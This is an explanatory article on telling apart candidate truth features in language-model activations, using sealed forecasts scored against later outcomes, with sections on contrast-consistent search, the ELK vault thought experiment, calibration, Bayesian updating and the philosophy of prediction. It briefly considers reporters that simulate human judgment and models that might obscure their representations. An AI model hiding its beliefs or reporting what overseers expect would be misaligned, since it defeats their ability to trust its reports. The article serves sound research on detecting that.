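# Using future outcomes and new experiments to choose between candidate truth features in language models

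## What is being chosen between, and why look to facts nobody knows yet?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It may repeat a misconception that is common in its training text, or give a false answer because human graders tend to like answers of that sort. Since the early 2020s, a number of researchers have therefore looked inside the model, instead of at its output, for a signal that separates true statements from false ones. They have found such signals, but a signal can match the truth on every question a researcher is able to check and still track something else, such as what most people think is true. One way to tell the signals apart is to score them on facts that nobody knew when the researchers fixed their labels, such as the result of next year's election, the outcome of a new experiment, or measurements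 that someone has deliberately kept back.

### Finding a direction without labels

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a property of the text that shows up in this space in a regular way, often as a direction, so that the further along it the point lies, the more strongly the text has the property. A probe is a small classifier that detects the feature from the activations. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

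Researchers usually train a probe on labeled examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that they can therefore find only concepts they have already defined well enough to label. The choice of layer also matters. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on early layers mostly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, and the truth direction for simple factual statements stabilizes only in later layers. Truth poses a further problem because the labels record what the labelers think is true.

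Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a way to train without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One of the two texts is true and the other false, and nobody tells the probe which. The model reads both. Since the two sets of activations differ in an uninteresting way (one text ends in "Yes"), the researchers subtract from each "Yes" text the average over all "Yes" texts, and do the same on the "No" side. They then look for a probe that gives the "Yes" text a probability p of being true, and the "No" text a probability q, so as to make this quantity small on average over many questions:

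(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that fail to add up to one. The second penalizes uncommitted answers, because without it a probe that answered 0.5 to everything would get a perfect score. For the cats, p = 0.9 and q = 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, which is good. Two answers of 0.5 give 0.25, and two answers of 0.9 give 1.45. But p = 0.2 and q = 0.9, which amounts to denying that cats are mammals, also gives 0.05. The formula gives the same score whether a direction points toward truth or toward falsehood, and in their evaluation Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate.

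The resulting probes were right 71.2% of the time, averaged over ten datasets and five models. The models' own answers, corrected for bias toward one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained with labels were right 83.7% of the time. A smaller result, from one model called UnifiedQA, is more direct evidence of what the probe reads. When the researchers primed UnifiedQA with a string of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In that case at least, the probe was reading something other than the model's upcoming answer. Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, objected that the other five models were hardly misled, so the evidence comes from one model.

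According to *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), the method is attractive because it does not assume that the model's truth-values agree with human labels. This is a real advantage, but it also means that the formula does not specify whose view of the truth the probe should find.

### The diamond in the vault

The worry about whose view a system reports is older than contrast-consistent search. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains it with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's locks, doors and other machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a given plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake that looks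 fine on video. A predictor that gets such a video right must have represented the swap somewhere, so the designers add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on cases where people know the answer.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as the answer. Suppose that in one training case a clumsy thief lifts the diamond in full view of the camera, and the person labeling the case writes "no, it is gone". Both reporters also answer no, the translator because the diamond is gone and the simulator because anyone watching would see that it is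 gone. The reporters agree in every case that people can label reliably, so more labels of the same kind will not help distinguish them. They disagree only over the convincing fake, where the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes, and there the human label is wrong or missing. Worse, if the labelers sometimes make mistakes, training will favor the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

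This ambiguity remains even without labels. What a person would conclude about the diamond also flips when the question is negated, so a feature that tracks human opinion can satisfy contrast-consistent search as well as one that tracks the model's own representation of the diamond.

### A few bits, or a great many

Burns answered this in a companion argument to the paper, and that argument introduced the idea of listing the candidates and choosing one. Burns reasoned that, on a typical question, a very capable model has some use for representing whether a claim is true and whether a person would think it true. It has little use for representing whether a particular celebrity would think it true, unless the prompt mentions that celebrity. The model should therefore consistently carry only a few truth-like features. A search could list them by finding one, then repeatedly looking for another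 that is uncorrelated with those already found. If the model's own belief is on a list of N candidates, picking it out takes log₂ N bits, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Burns expected to need one to three bits, enough for two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, enough for 1,024, would make little difference.

The argument makes the substantial assumption that the model is not trying to obscure its own representations. If this is false, the model's belief may not be among the candidates, and no method of choosing between them would find it. "Belief" here can mean whatever in the model leads it to make consistently successful predictions.

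Burns suggested getting the bits needed to choose between the features from questions that no person can answer. One example is whether a compound that no chemist has ever made would melt below 200 degrees. The feature for human opinion should be near 50/50, while the feature for the model's belief should be confident one way or the other if the model is good enough at chemistry. One can then pick the confident feature without making the compound.

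An obvious objection is that a simulated human may be confident and wrong. The person looking at the fake diamond, for example, does not put the odds at 50/50. Burns replied that the tester can choose questions on which people plainly have no opinion. That seems right, and with only two candidates it may be enough. But it tests confidence, which can come from many things besides knowledge. A feature that follows what an astrologer or a badly motivated AI would say could be just as definite about the melting point. Making the compound and heating it will show which of the confident candidates was right, including whether a simulated human was sure of the wrong answer.

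Other researchers doubted that the list would be short. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) begins with a simple proof that negation-consistency alone does not rule out any yes-or-no property of questions. Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" text probability 1 and the "No" text probability 0 when a question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities, p and q, then always sum to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the quantity that contrast-consistent search minimizes is exactly zero. The proof does not show that a linear probe on a real model could express every such property, or that training would find it.

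In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added a line to each prompt giving the opinion of Alice, a character whom the prompt describes as an expert everyone copies, and chose at random whether she thought the review was positive or negative. Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods then produced probes that accurately predicted Alice's stated opinion but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues say they do not know whether the probes had found a feature for Alice's belief. The probes may only have detected whether the word attributed to Alice matched the word at the end of the prompt. In either case, the methods picked out the most prominent feature, and Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and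 Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found no technique that reliably avoids this.

Farquhar and colleagues also replied directly to Burns. They argued that features representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people are useful for predicting internet text, and that models have room for a great many features. Huben had made much the same point a year earlier, expecting hundreds of truth-like features rather than the three Burns had described.

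Some evidence suggests that models carry features of this kind. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave short stories to Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps in almond milk while Noor is busy elsewhere. Linear probes at many places inside the model could read off whether the pitcher really held almond milk. Probes at a smaller group of places in the middle layers could also read off, with over 80% accuracy, whether Noor *thought* it did. So a model can represent both the facts of a story and a character's mistaken view of them at once. But the story itself makes Noor's view relevant, which is the exception Burns allowed for. The experiment does not show how many such features are active when nobody in the text has an opinion.

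Some newer results look more favorable to Burns. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. The model took on the role completely when asked who it was, yet a truth probe's readings changed little. Claims accepted in Darwin's time but rejected now still read as false, although less firmly than false claims that Darwin would also have rejected. These readings could reflect the model's own belief. They could equally reflect present-day opinion, since the researchers trained the probe on statements with present-day labels of true and false, and a feature for what informed people now believe would have given the same readings.

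A longer list of candidates adds few bits to the choice, since 256 candidates take eight bits and a million take only twenty. A more serious problem is that one cannot choose a feature the search never found, and the more features there are, the harder it is to be sure that the search found the model's own belief. A long list will also contain nearly identical candidates, such as the model's belief and a simulated expert who differs from it on a single topic. These two give the same answer to almost every question, and only the questions on which they disagree help tell them apart.

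### Outcomes as the missing labels

Labels written today record what people believe today, so a candidate that follows informed opinion will match them about as well as any candidate can. To put that candidate at a disadvantage, we need a *held-out observable*, a fact that the labelers do not know and the model has not trained on, but that someone can observe later.

There are three kinds of such facts. The first is a future event, such as whether the central bank will raise its rate in March. The second is the result of a new experiment, such as melting the compound, where there is no answer until somebody does the work. The third is withheld data, such as readings that a weather station's owner has kept private, where the answer already exists, so nobody has to wait for it. All three require *resolution*, which means that someone declares the outcome by a rule stated in advance. They also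 depend on the model's *training cutoff*, the date after which no text entered its training data, because the model may already contain the answer to a question that resolved before then. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), a study of how researchers test forecasting by language models, treats predictions about future events as the gold standard, although waiting for the outcomes can take years.

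Once the outcomes are known, the tester can score each candidate's probabilities with either of two standard measures, the Brier score and the log score. Lower is better for both, as defined here. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A candidate that gave 0.8 to a rate rise scores 0.04 if the rise comes and 0.64 if it does not, and a candidate that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time. The log score is −log₂ of the probability that the candidate gave to what actually happened. The same 0.8 scores 0.32 bits if the rise comes and 2.32 bits if it does not, and always answering 0.5 scores exactly 1 bit per question. Under either measure, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. The measures differ mainly in how much they penalize confident errors.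 A candidate that gave 0.99 to an event that failed to happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log score of 6.64 bits, on a scale with no maximum.

Four candidates matter most. Suppose the question is whether the river at a town bridge will rise above 4 meters on March 1. Hydrologists expect it to peak at 3.5 meters. But the model's internal state points to a flood above 4 meters, driftwood jamming the gauge at 3.8 meters, and a line of mud on the bridge that will later show everyone how high the water came.

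| Candidate | What it follows | "Above four meters?" |
|---|---|---|
| Model-belief | what the model itself takes to be the case | Yes |
| Current-belief | what informed people believe at labeling time, when the tester freezes the candidates and any human labels | No |
| Later-belief | what informed people will believe once the outcome is in | Yes |
| Record | what an instrument, a source or an adjudicator will report | No |

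All four candidates are features inside the model now. The later-belief candidate carries the model's present estimate of what people will come to think, and the record candidate carries its present estimate of what the gauge will show. In the vault story, the direct translator corresponds to the model-belief candidate. The human simulator corresponds to the current-belief candidate on questions still open at labeling time.

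Suppose instead that the model expects the gauge to work, and it does. The river passes four meters, the gauge shows it, and everyone agrees. The current-belief candidate answered no, so it loses, while the other three answered yes and remain tied. In the jammed-gauge case, if the gauge reading decides the question, the model-belief candidate loses even though it is right about the water.

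## How would such a test be run, step by step?

In the example of the flood at the bridge, each candidate gave a yes-or-no answer to a single question. A usable test needs many questions, with probabilities as answers, and the tester has to make nearly all the decisions before the first outcome is known. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Freeze the model and the candidates: the model's weights, the wording of the prompt and, for each candidate, the probe and the exact place where it reads the activations.
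2. Write the questions, each with a deadline and a rule for declaring the outcome.
3. Run the model on every question, record each candidate's probability and seal the record.
4. Wait for the events, run the experiments or open the withheld data.
5. Score each candidate's probabilities against the outcomes.
6. Update the probability that each candidate is the right one.
7. Stop according to a rule written down before step 3.

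### Freezing, sealing and stopping

Freezing covers the probe's preprocessing and how it reads the model's activations, as well as its weights. Contrast-consistent search subtracts an average taken over all the "Yes" texts, so a tester who recomputes that average on the new questions changes every candidate. There are also many ways to read activations. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model built for forecasting. They tried all 36 layers, three ways of pooling activations across the text and several points in the model's written reasoning. Two of the pooling methods ranked forecasts about equally well, but one was persistently overconfident. A tester who chooses among such options after seeing the outcomes has used those outcomes to build the candidate.

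The end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, is probably the safest place to read. A probe that reads later may only pick up a probability that the model has already written down. When Sarfati and colleagues removed the cases where the reasoning had already revealed the answer, their probe's advantage in ranking on one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, was no longer clearly above zero, although only 423 cases remained.

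Sarfati and colleagues print a question about where Rangers and Club Brugge will play the second leg of a football tie. It includes the date, the form of an acceptable answer, and the source that will settle it, which is the official UEFA fixture list. The tester would turn it into a yes-or-no question about one stadium and say how it will be resolved if there is no match. The tester must also decide whether to include news articles in the prompt. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, found that without web search the system did worse than answering 50% every time. All the candidates come from the same run of the model, so any articles would be the same for all of them.

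To seal the record, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that anyone can recompute from the file later and that changes if even one digit in the file changes. The tester also records what people believe at this point. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of AI forecasting, collected forecasts from 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record on geopolitical questions. Each person answered 20 questions drawn from the same set of 200, and the benchmark scored each group's median. Because the candidates are unlabeled, the tester can use a median like this to help identify the current-belief candidate.

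The test might stop when one candidate reaches 95%, or after 300 questions. The tester should apply this rule only after every question in a batch has reached its deadline. A question like "Will the minister resign by December?" can resolve yes in June but can't resolve no before December, so stopping in June would leave too many yes answers among the resolved questions.

### Which end means "true"?

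When a probe is found without labels, someone still has to decide which direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the direction that gave higher accuracy, and Canavan and colleagues chose the one that better ranked true statements above false ones, so both used the true answers to choose. If the tester used future outcomes in the same way, a candidate that was reliably wrong could win, because the tester would reverse its answers. On three questions, any yes-or-no candidate would get at least two right if the tester could pick the better direction afterward.

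Orienting the probe with settled facts uses up no future outcomes. Every serious candidate counts "cats are mammals" as true, so a label for that statement favors none of them. If a probe is right on 71% of such questions, about the average that Burns and colleagues reported, a majority vote over 15 labels will orient it correctly about 96% of the time, provided its errors are independent. The same 15 labels can be used for every candidate.

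But an orientation learned on one kind of sentence may not hold on another. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) require a belief-like feature to work the same way across subjects, and they would count a direction that flips between topics as a different code. In earlier work, they tested probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences. The 15 labeled sentences should therefore include negations and come from the test's topics.

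Burns and colleagues say it is also possible in principle to tell which end of the probe means "false" without using labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" at one end and "cats are reptiles" at the other. If the two statements have opposite truth values, then "cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" is false, so the end where the probe puts that sentence is the false end. This only works if the model represents the combined sentence properly.

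### Turning a score into a probability

Burns and colleagues combine the "Yes" and "No" probabilities into a single score by averaging p with 1 − q, so the earlier p = 0.9 and q = 0.2 for the cats become 0.85. Statements scored 0.85 are not guaranteed to be true 85% of the time. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that many probes output a distance from a boundary, and that converting this distance to a number between 0 and 1 does not calibrate it.

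The training formula makes this worse, because its penalty on uncommitted answers pushes the probe toward certainty. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a candidate correctly favors that outcome but gives it a probability of 0.99. Its expected log score, where lower is better, is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 6.64, or about 2 bits. A probability of 0.7 would score 0.88 bits and 0.5 would score 1 bit, so the candidate scores worse than a coin flip even though it favors the likelier outcome.

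A common remedy, Platt scaling, replaces the raw score s with

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

and chooses a and b to give the best log score on questions with known outcomes. The number a stretches or shrinks the scores and b shifts them. If a comes out negative it reverses the probe, so this step can also do the orienting. Apart from such a reversal, the formula cannot change the order in which a candidate ranks the questions, so it cannot supply knowledge that the candidate lacks. With only two numbers to fit, a hundred or so resolved questions is a reasonable budget, and again all candidates can share them. Training a new probe takes far more. Sarfati and colleagues used 3,945 questions for each of two general-purpose models.

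These labels must come from forecasts. On easy settled facts, a good probe separates true from false almost perfectly, so the best-fitting a becomes enormous and every probability ends up near 0 or 1. The tester needs questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff but before labeling time, and should not reuse them afterwards. They should also resemble the questions in the test, because calibration can be worse on other kinds of questions. Sarfati and colleagues measured the average gap between the probability given and how often the forecasts came true. For their probe, this calibration error was 0.044 on questions like those it was trained on, 0.064 on sports questions and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera.

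If the model is overconfident, a feature that accurately represents its degrees of belief will be overconfident too, and calibration will remove that overconfidence from the scores. The test then compares how much information each candidate carries about the outcomes, which is not quite the same as finding the candidate that represents the model's own confidence. It therefore makes sense to publish the raw scores beside the calibrated ones.

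### Questions the model cannot know the answer to

Rescaling helps only if a feature's values carry information about how likely an event is. An on/off feature would be off for both an event with a 5% chance and one with a 45% chance, so rescaling could not separate them. A model cannot know whether a river will flood in March the way it can know that cats are mammals, so a feature that carries its belief about the flood should take intermediate values and change with the evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly argue that if a model has on/off beliefs, most of them should be true on questions where we expect it to know the answer, whereas graded beliefs should do well under a scoring rule such as the Brier score.

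The feature may also fail to respond to open forecasts at all. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave 16 models statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They found a third signal, distinct from the ones for true and false, and showed that yes-or-no probes often confidently classified such statements as true or false. They did not test future events, so their work doesn't show whether a model treats an open forecast as weakly true, weakly false or neither. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to math problems with political opinions, and the methods they tested gave the opinions scores about as confident as those for the math. A confident score on an open question is therefore weak evidence that the model has a belief about it.

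A score near 0.5 is also hard to interpret. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that the model may be unsure or the probe may be weak. To check, the tester can include questions about the future whose answers are nearly certain, such as whether it will snow in Cairo next July. A candidate that stays near 0.5 on these is of little use for judging claims about the future, and the tester can drop it before the sealed run without using up any outcomes.

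A result from Sarfati and colleagues gives some reason to expect a usable signal. Their probe, read at the end of the prompt, could already rank a forecast that would prove right above one that would prove wrong about 76% of the time. But they had trained the probe on outcomes, and it estimated whether the model's answer would be correct, not whether a given statement is true.

### Updating on the outcomes

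Let H_A be the hypothesis that events happen with the probabilities that candidate A gave them, let H_B be the same for candidate B, and let D be the outcomes. The probability that H_A holds and D occurs can be written in two ways:

P(H_A | D) × P(D) = P(D | H_A) × P(H_A)

The same holds for H_B. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(D), which leaves Bayes' rule in its odds form:

P(H_A | D) / P(H_B | D) = [P(H_A) / P(H_B)] × [P(D | H_A) / P(D | H_B)]

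The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the last ratio, called the Bayes factor. The *likelihood*, P(D | H_A), is the product of the probabilities that A gave to what actually happened. If A gave an event probability p, the event contributes a factor of p if it happened and 1 − p if it did not.

Take three questions that resolve yes, no and yes. A gave 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, and B gave 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6.

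| Outcome | A's probability for it | B's probability for it | Ratio | Bits in favor of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.68 |
| No | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.49 |
| Yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.504 | 0.15 | 3.36 | 1.75 |

If the odds started even, they are now 3.36 to 1, so H_A has a probability of 3.36 / 4.36, or 77%. The 1.75 bits are also the difference between the two total log scores, 2.74 for B and 0.99 for A. The Brier score has no such link to Bayes' rule, which is a good reason to use the log score for the update.

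Three questions provide only weak evidence. If the last event had not happened, the likelihoods would have been 0.056 for A and 0.1 for B, and A's probability would have been 36% instead of 77%. Even with 64 markets, *AIA Forecaster* could not statistically distinguish its system from the market price. The 77% also depends on there being only two candidates. If A had seven rivals that all answered as B did, and all eight candidates started out equally likely, A would rise from 12.5% to only 32%.

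The tester has to fix each probe's orientation first. Suppose a third candidate gave probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, for a likelihood of 0.006. If the tester then decides that the probe was upside down, the probabilities become 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, and the likelihood rises to 0.504. That decision multiplies the likelihood by 84, a far larger factor than the one separating A from B after the three outcomes.

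Before the test, it is sensible to limit all probabilities to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99, because a candidate that gives exactly 0 to something that happens has a likelihood of zero, however good its other forecasts are. The tester should also decide in advance which questions to group. Multiplying the probabilities treats the outcomes as independent given the forecasts, but two questions about the same central bank meeting are closer to one question.

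The update also lets the tester limit the risk of stopping when the wrong candidate is ahead. Suppose that A's probabilities are correct, and that on the next question A gives a and B gives b. The likelihood ratio in favor of B will be multiplied by b/a with probability a, and by (1 − b)/(1 − a) with probability 1 − a. The average multiplier is b + (1 − b) = 1, so the ratio is not expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 19, which would take B from even odds to 95%, is therefore at most 1 in 19, however often the tester checks.

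The test measures how well the candidates forecast. If A's probabilities fit the outcomes, we can conclude that A is the model's belief only by also assuming that the model's belief forecasts better than the other candidates on these questions.

### When every candidate scores badly

Bayes' rule divides 100% of the probability among the listed hypotheses, so some candidate will come out ahead even if all of them are poor. If 10 of 100 questions resolve yes, and candidate A gave every question a probability of 0.3 while candidate B gave 0.4, A wins by almost 16 bits. Those odds of about 60,000 to 1 make A look certain. But forecasting 0.1 for every question would have beaten A by nearly 17 bits.

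The tester can guard against this by adding dummy candidates. One that always answers 0.5 is too easy to beat. In this example, A's Brier score of 0.13 is much better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5, but worse than the 0.09 from always answering 0.1. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which scored models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compares them with the base rate because a constant forecast already does well when most questions resolve the same way. In a sealed test, the base rate has to come from the calibration questions, since taking it from the outcomes would give the dummy an advantage. The list should also include the human median and the model's own stated forecast.

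If a dummy wins, the tester should not name a winner among the features. The model's activations may hold no useful information about these questions, or they may hold information that the search for candidates missed. The tester can distinguish these cases by training a supervised probe on earlier resolved questions and scoring it on the new ones. If the probe beats the base rate and no candidate does, the activations hold information about the outcomes, and the problem is in the search or the calibration. If the probe also fails, the activations probably hold little information about such questions, though a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

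A candidate that beats the dummies carries real information about the outcomes. But the highest-scoring candidate may still track the beliefs of a simulated expert who is right fairly often, and its score can't show whether a better feature is missing from the list.

### How much of this has anyone done?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of the whole procedure on a model's internal features. In the closest work, Sarfati and colleagues showed that probes can improve on a forecasting model's stated confidence. On Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the probe and the stated confidence were equally good at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones, but the stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.093, about twice the probe's 0.044. The gap was wider on GLM-4.7-Flash, which had no special training for their forecasting task. There, the stated confidence had an error of 0.287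 and the probe 0.054. However, the researchers used questions that had already resolved, trained the probes on outcomes, and were not choosing between candidate truth features.

The other half of the procedure, recording predictions before the outcomes are known, is already routine for models' stated forecasts, but not for their internal representations. *AIA Forecaster*, for example, drew 250 questions a night from live markets and recorded its forecasts before the markets resolved. With an open-weight model, reading a dozen frozen probes during the same run would take very little extra compute.

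## Why should predicting a new fact count for more than fitting a known one?

Sealing forecasts and waiting for the outcomes can take months, while a tester could score the candidates on thousands of settled facts right away. The wait makes sense only if success on new facts is better evidence than success on old ones. Philosophers of science have long debated whether it is, mostly for scientific theories. In their terms, a theory *accommodates* a fact if someone designed the theory to fit it, and *predicts* the fact if it fits without having been designed to. *Predictivism* is the view that predictions support a theory more strongly than accommodations do.

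The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance and must therefore be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary".

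### New, or only unused?

Karl Popper counted a fact as novel if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory. In 1973 Elie Zahar suggested a different test, which John Worrall developed. On their view, a known fact can still count as a prediction as long as the theorist did not use it to build the theory. Philosophers call this *use-novelty*.

The standard example is the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the planet's closest point to the sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's laws allow. Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, gives the right shift, and on the usual account he did not use Mercury to construct it. The fact was therefore old in time but use-novel. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, considers use-novelty clearly a better notion than novelty in time, because any benefit of prediction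 also exists when the data were old but played no part in constructing the theory.

Critics find it odd that the strength of evidence should depend on what a theorist had in mind. Worrall instead asks whether the theorist *needed* the fact to build the theory. For example, the wave theory of light does not fix the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits, but that pattern then supports the theory with the wavelength added only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that is new support. Worrall's question is even easier to answer for a probe, because the researcher can keep a record of all the data used to build it.

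### What the eclipse of 1919 was worth

Einstein's theory also implied that starlight passing close to the sun bends by 1.74 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Nobody had measured this bending. In November 1919, Arthur Eddington announced that photographs of an eclipse agreed with Einstein, and newspapers made Einstein famous. The case also helped inspire Popper's philosophy.

Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, examined what physicists wrote for one another. For the first two or three years, most of them gave the bending of light and the orbit of Mercury equal weight. Over the next couple of decades, experts came to see Mercury's orbit as the stronger evidence, partly because the measurements were more accurate and partly because the calculation tested a deeper part of the theory. In the technical literature after 1923, Brush found only one physicist, R. C. Tolman,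 who explicitly counted the bending of light as better evidence because Einstein had predicted it.

The old fact even had an advantage, because astronomers had spent decades trying to explain Mercury's orbit without a new theory of gravity and had failed. The bending of light was new, so somebody might still find another explanation. Some critics suggested that an extended atmosphere around the sun was refracting the starlight (Brush, 2010, *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution*). Einstein's supporters needed several years to rule out such alternatives. An atmosphere that dense, for example, would also slow down passing comets. Similarly, when a candidate truth feature has just got some new outcomes right, there may be another explanation that nobody has found yet.

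An earlier version of Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would deflect starlight by 0.87 arcseconds. German astronomers traveled to the Crimea to measure the deflection during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians arrested them. Accurate measurements would have given twice the predicted value, and the 1.74 arcseconds that Einstein derived in 1915 would then have fitted a known fact. The equations would have been the same, and it is hard to see how the astronomers' arrest could make them better supported. This strengthens the case against temporal novelty. But people would have wondered whether Einstein had adjusted the theory to get the doubled value, and that kind of suspicion is much of the reason for giving predictions more weight.

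### What a successful prediction tells us about the method

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, asks us to imagine someone who watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, reads back the results and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. Someone else predicts all 100 results before the first toss, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both people have asserted the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses support it. Yet most people would put the chance of heads on the last toss at about 1/2 in the first case and close to 1 in the second.

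1. There is some small chance that a person has a reliable method of predicting the coin.
2. Someone with such a method would get 99 tosses right, while a guesser would do so with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰.
3. So 99 correct predictions make a reliable method overwhelmingly likely. Even if its chance was one in a billion beforehand, the odds in its favor are now about 6 × 10²⁰ to 1.
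4. A reliable method will probably be right about the 100th toss too.

The second step fails for the person who read the results back, because anyone can do that even without a method. The argument also depends on our not knowing how reliable the method is. Maher points out that if we already knew it was reliable, or knew it was pure guesswork, the difference between the two people would normally disappear.

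Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. We then trust both people about equally on the 100th toss, because we can see the pattern for ourselves. Lange concludes that the original difference in trust arose because the sequence looked like an arbitrary list, in which early items are no evidence about later ones. Correct predictions suggest that the items are connected in a way we have not noticed. Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that the order of theory and evidence has no scientifically significant role in Maher's account.

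Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. If she designed her theory to fit the data, the design explains the fit, and we learn nothing about her aim. If she did not, the fit is evidence that her way of choosing theories is reliably aimed at the truth, which is a reason to believe the theory. White thinks prediction keeps this advantage even for scientists who know all the available evidence, because they still cannot be certain how reliable their instruments and standards of reasoning are. Most predictivists hold a less bold view, *weak predictivism*, on which a successful prediction matters only as a sign of some other virtue, such as a good method.

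Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, offer another candidate for that virtue. Measurements contain errors, so even a good theory will miss some of the data slightly. A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit the errors as well, and it will then do worse on new data. This is called overfitting. Suppose Annie sees all the data before proposing a theory, while Penny sees only the first half, proposes a theory and then predicts the second half accurately. Annie may have overfitted the whole data set. Penny cannot have fitted the errors in the half she had not seen, and if she had badly overfitted the first half, her predictions would probably have failed.

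Sometimes we can check for overfitting directly. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate how well a model will predict new data:

score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, the logarithm is natural and higher scores are better. If a straight line with two parameters has a log probability of −30, it scores −32. A wavy curve with ten parameters might fit better, at −25, but it scores only −35, so we should expect the line to predict better. It doesn't matter who saw which data if we can calculate such scores for Penny's theory and Annie's, or if they propose the same theory. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a poor method only when it has no guard against overfitting.

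### The case for ignoring history

Mill and Keynes's side argues that the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence depends only on the hypothesis and the evidence, not on when somebody thought of the hypothesis. Keynes also explained that prediction seems special because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some reason for it, and that reason supports the hypothesis along with the data. If they were only guessing, proposing the hypothesis early adds no support.

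Colin Howson put the point in terms of probabilities. Suppose that two rival theories each start with a probability of 0.3. One implies that a certain constant equals 7. The other allows ten equally likely values, and its defender picks 7 after an experiment gives that result. The version with 7 filled in started with a probability of only 0.03. Both now fit the experiment perfectly, so the theory that predicted the result is ten times as probable as the one adjusted to it. The adjusted version is less probable because the second theory's 0.3 was divided among ten values, and the calculation doesn't depend on when its defender picked 7.

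Maher accepts that probability depends on the hypothesis and the evidence, but replies that our evidence can include the fact that somebody predicted the result. This fact is informative when we don't know how the person arrived at the hypothesis. The reply seems right, but Keynes is still right about an evaluator who already knows the reasons, the method and the number of alternatives tried. The two sides differ little in practice, because weak predictivists treat prediction as a sign of the kind of prior reasons Keynes had in mind.

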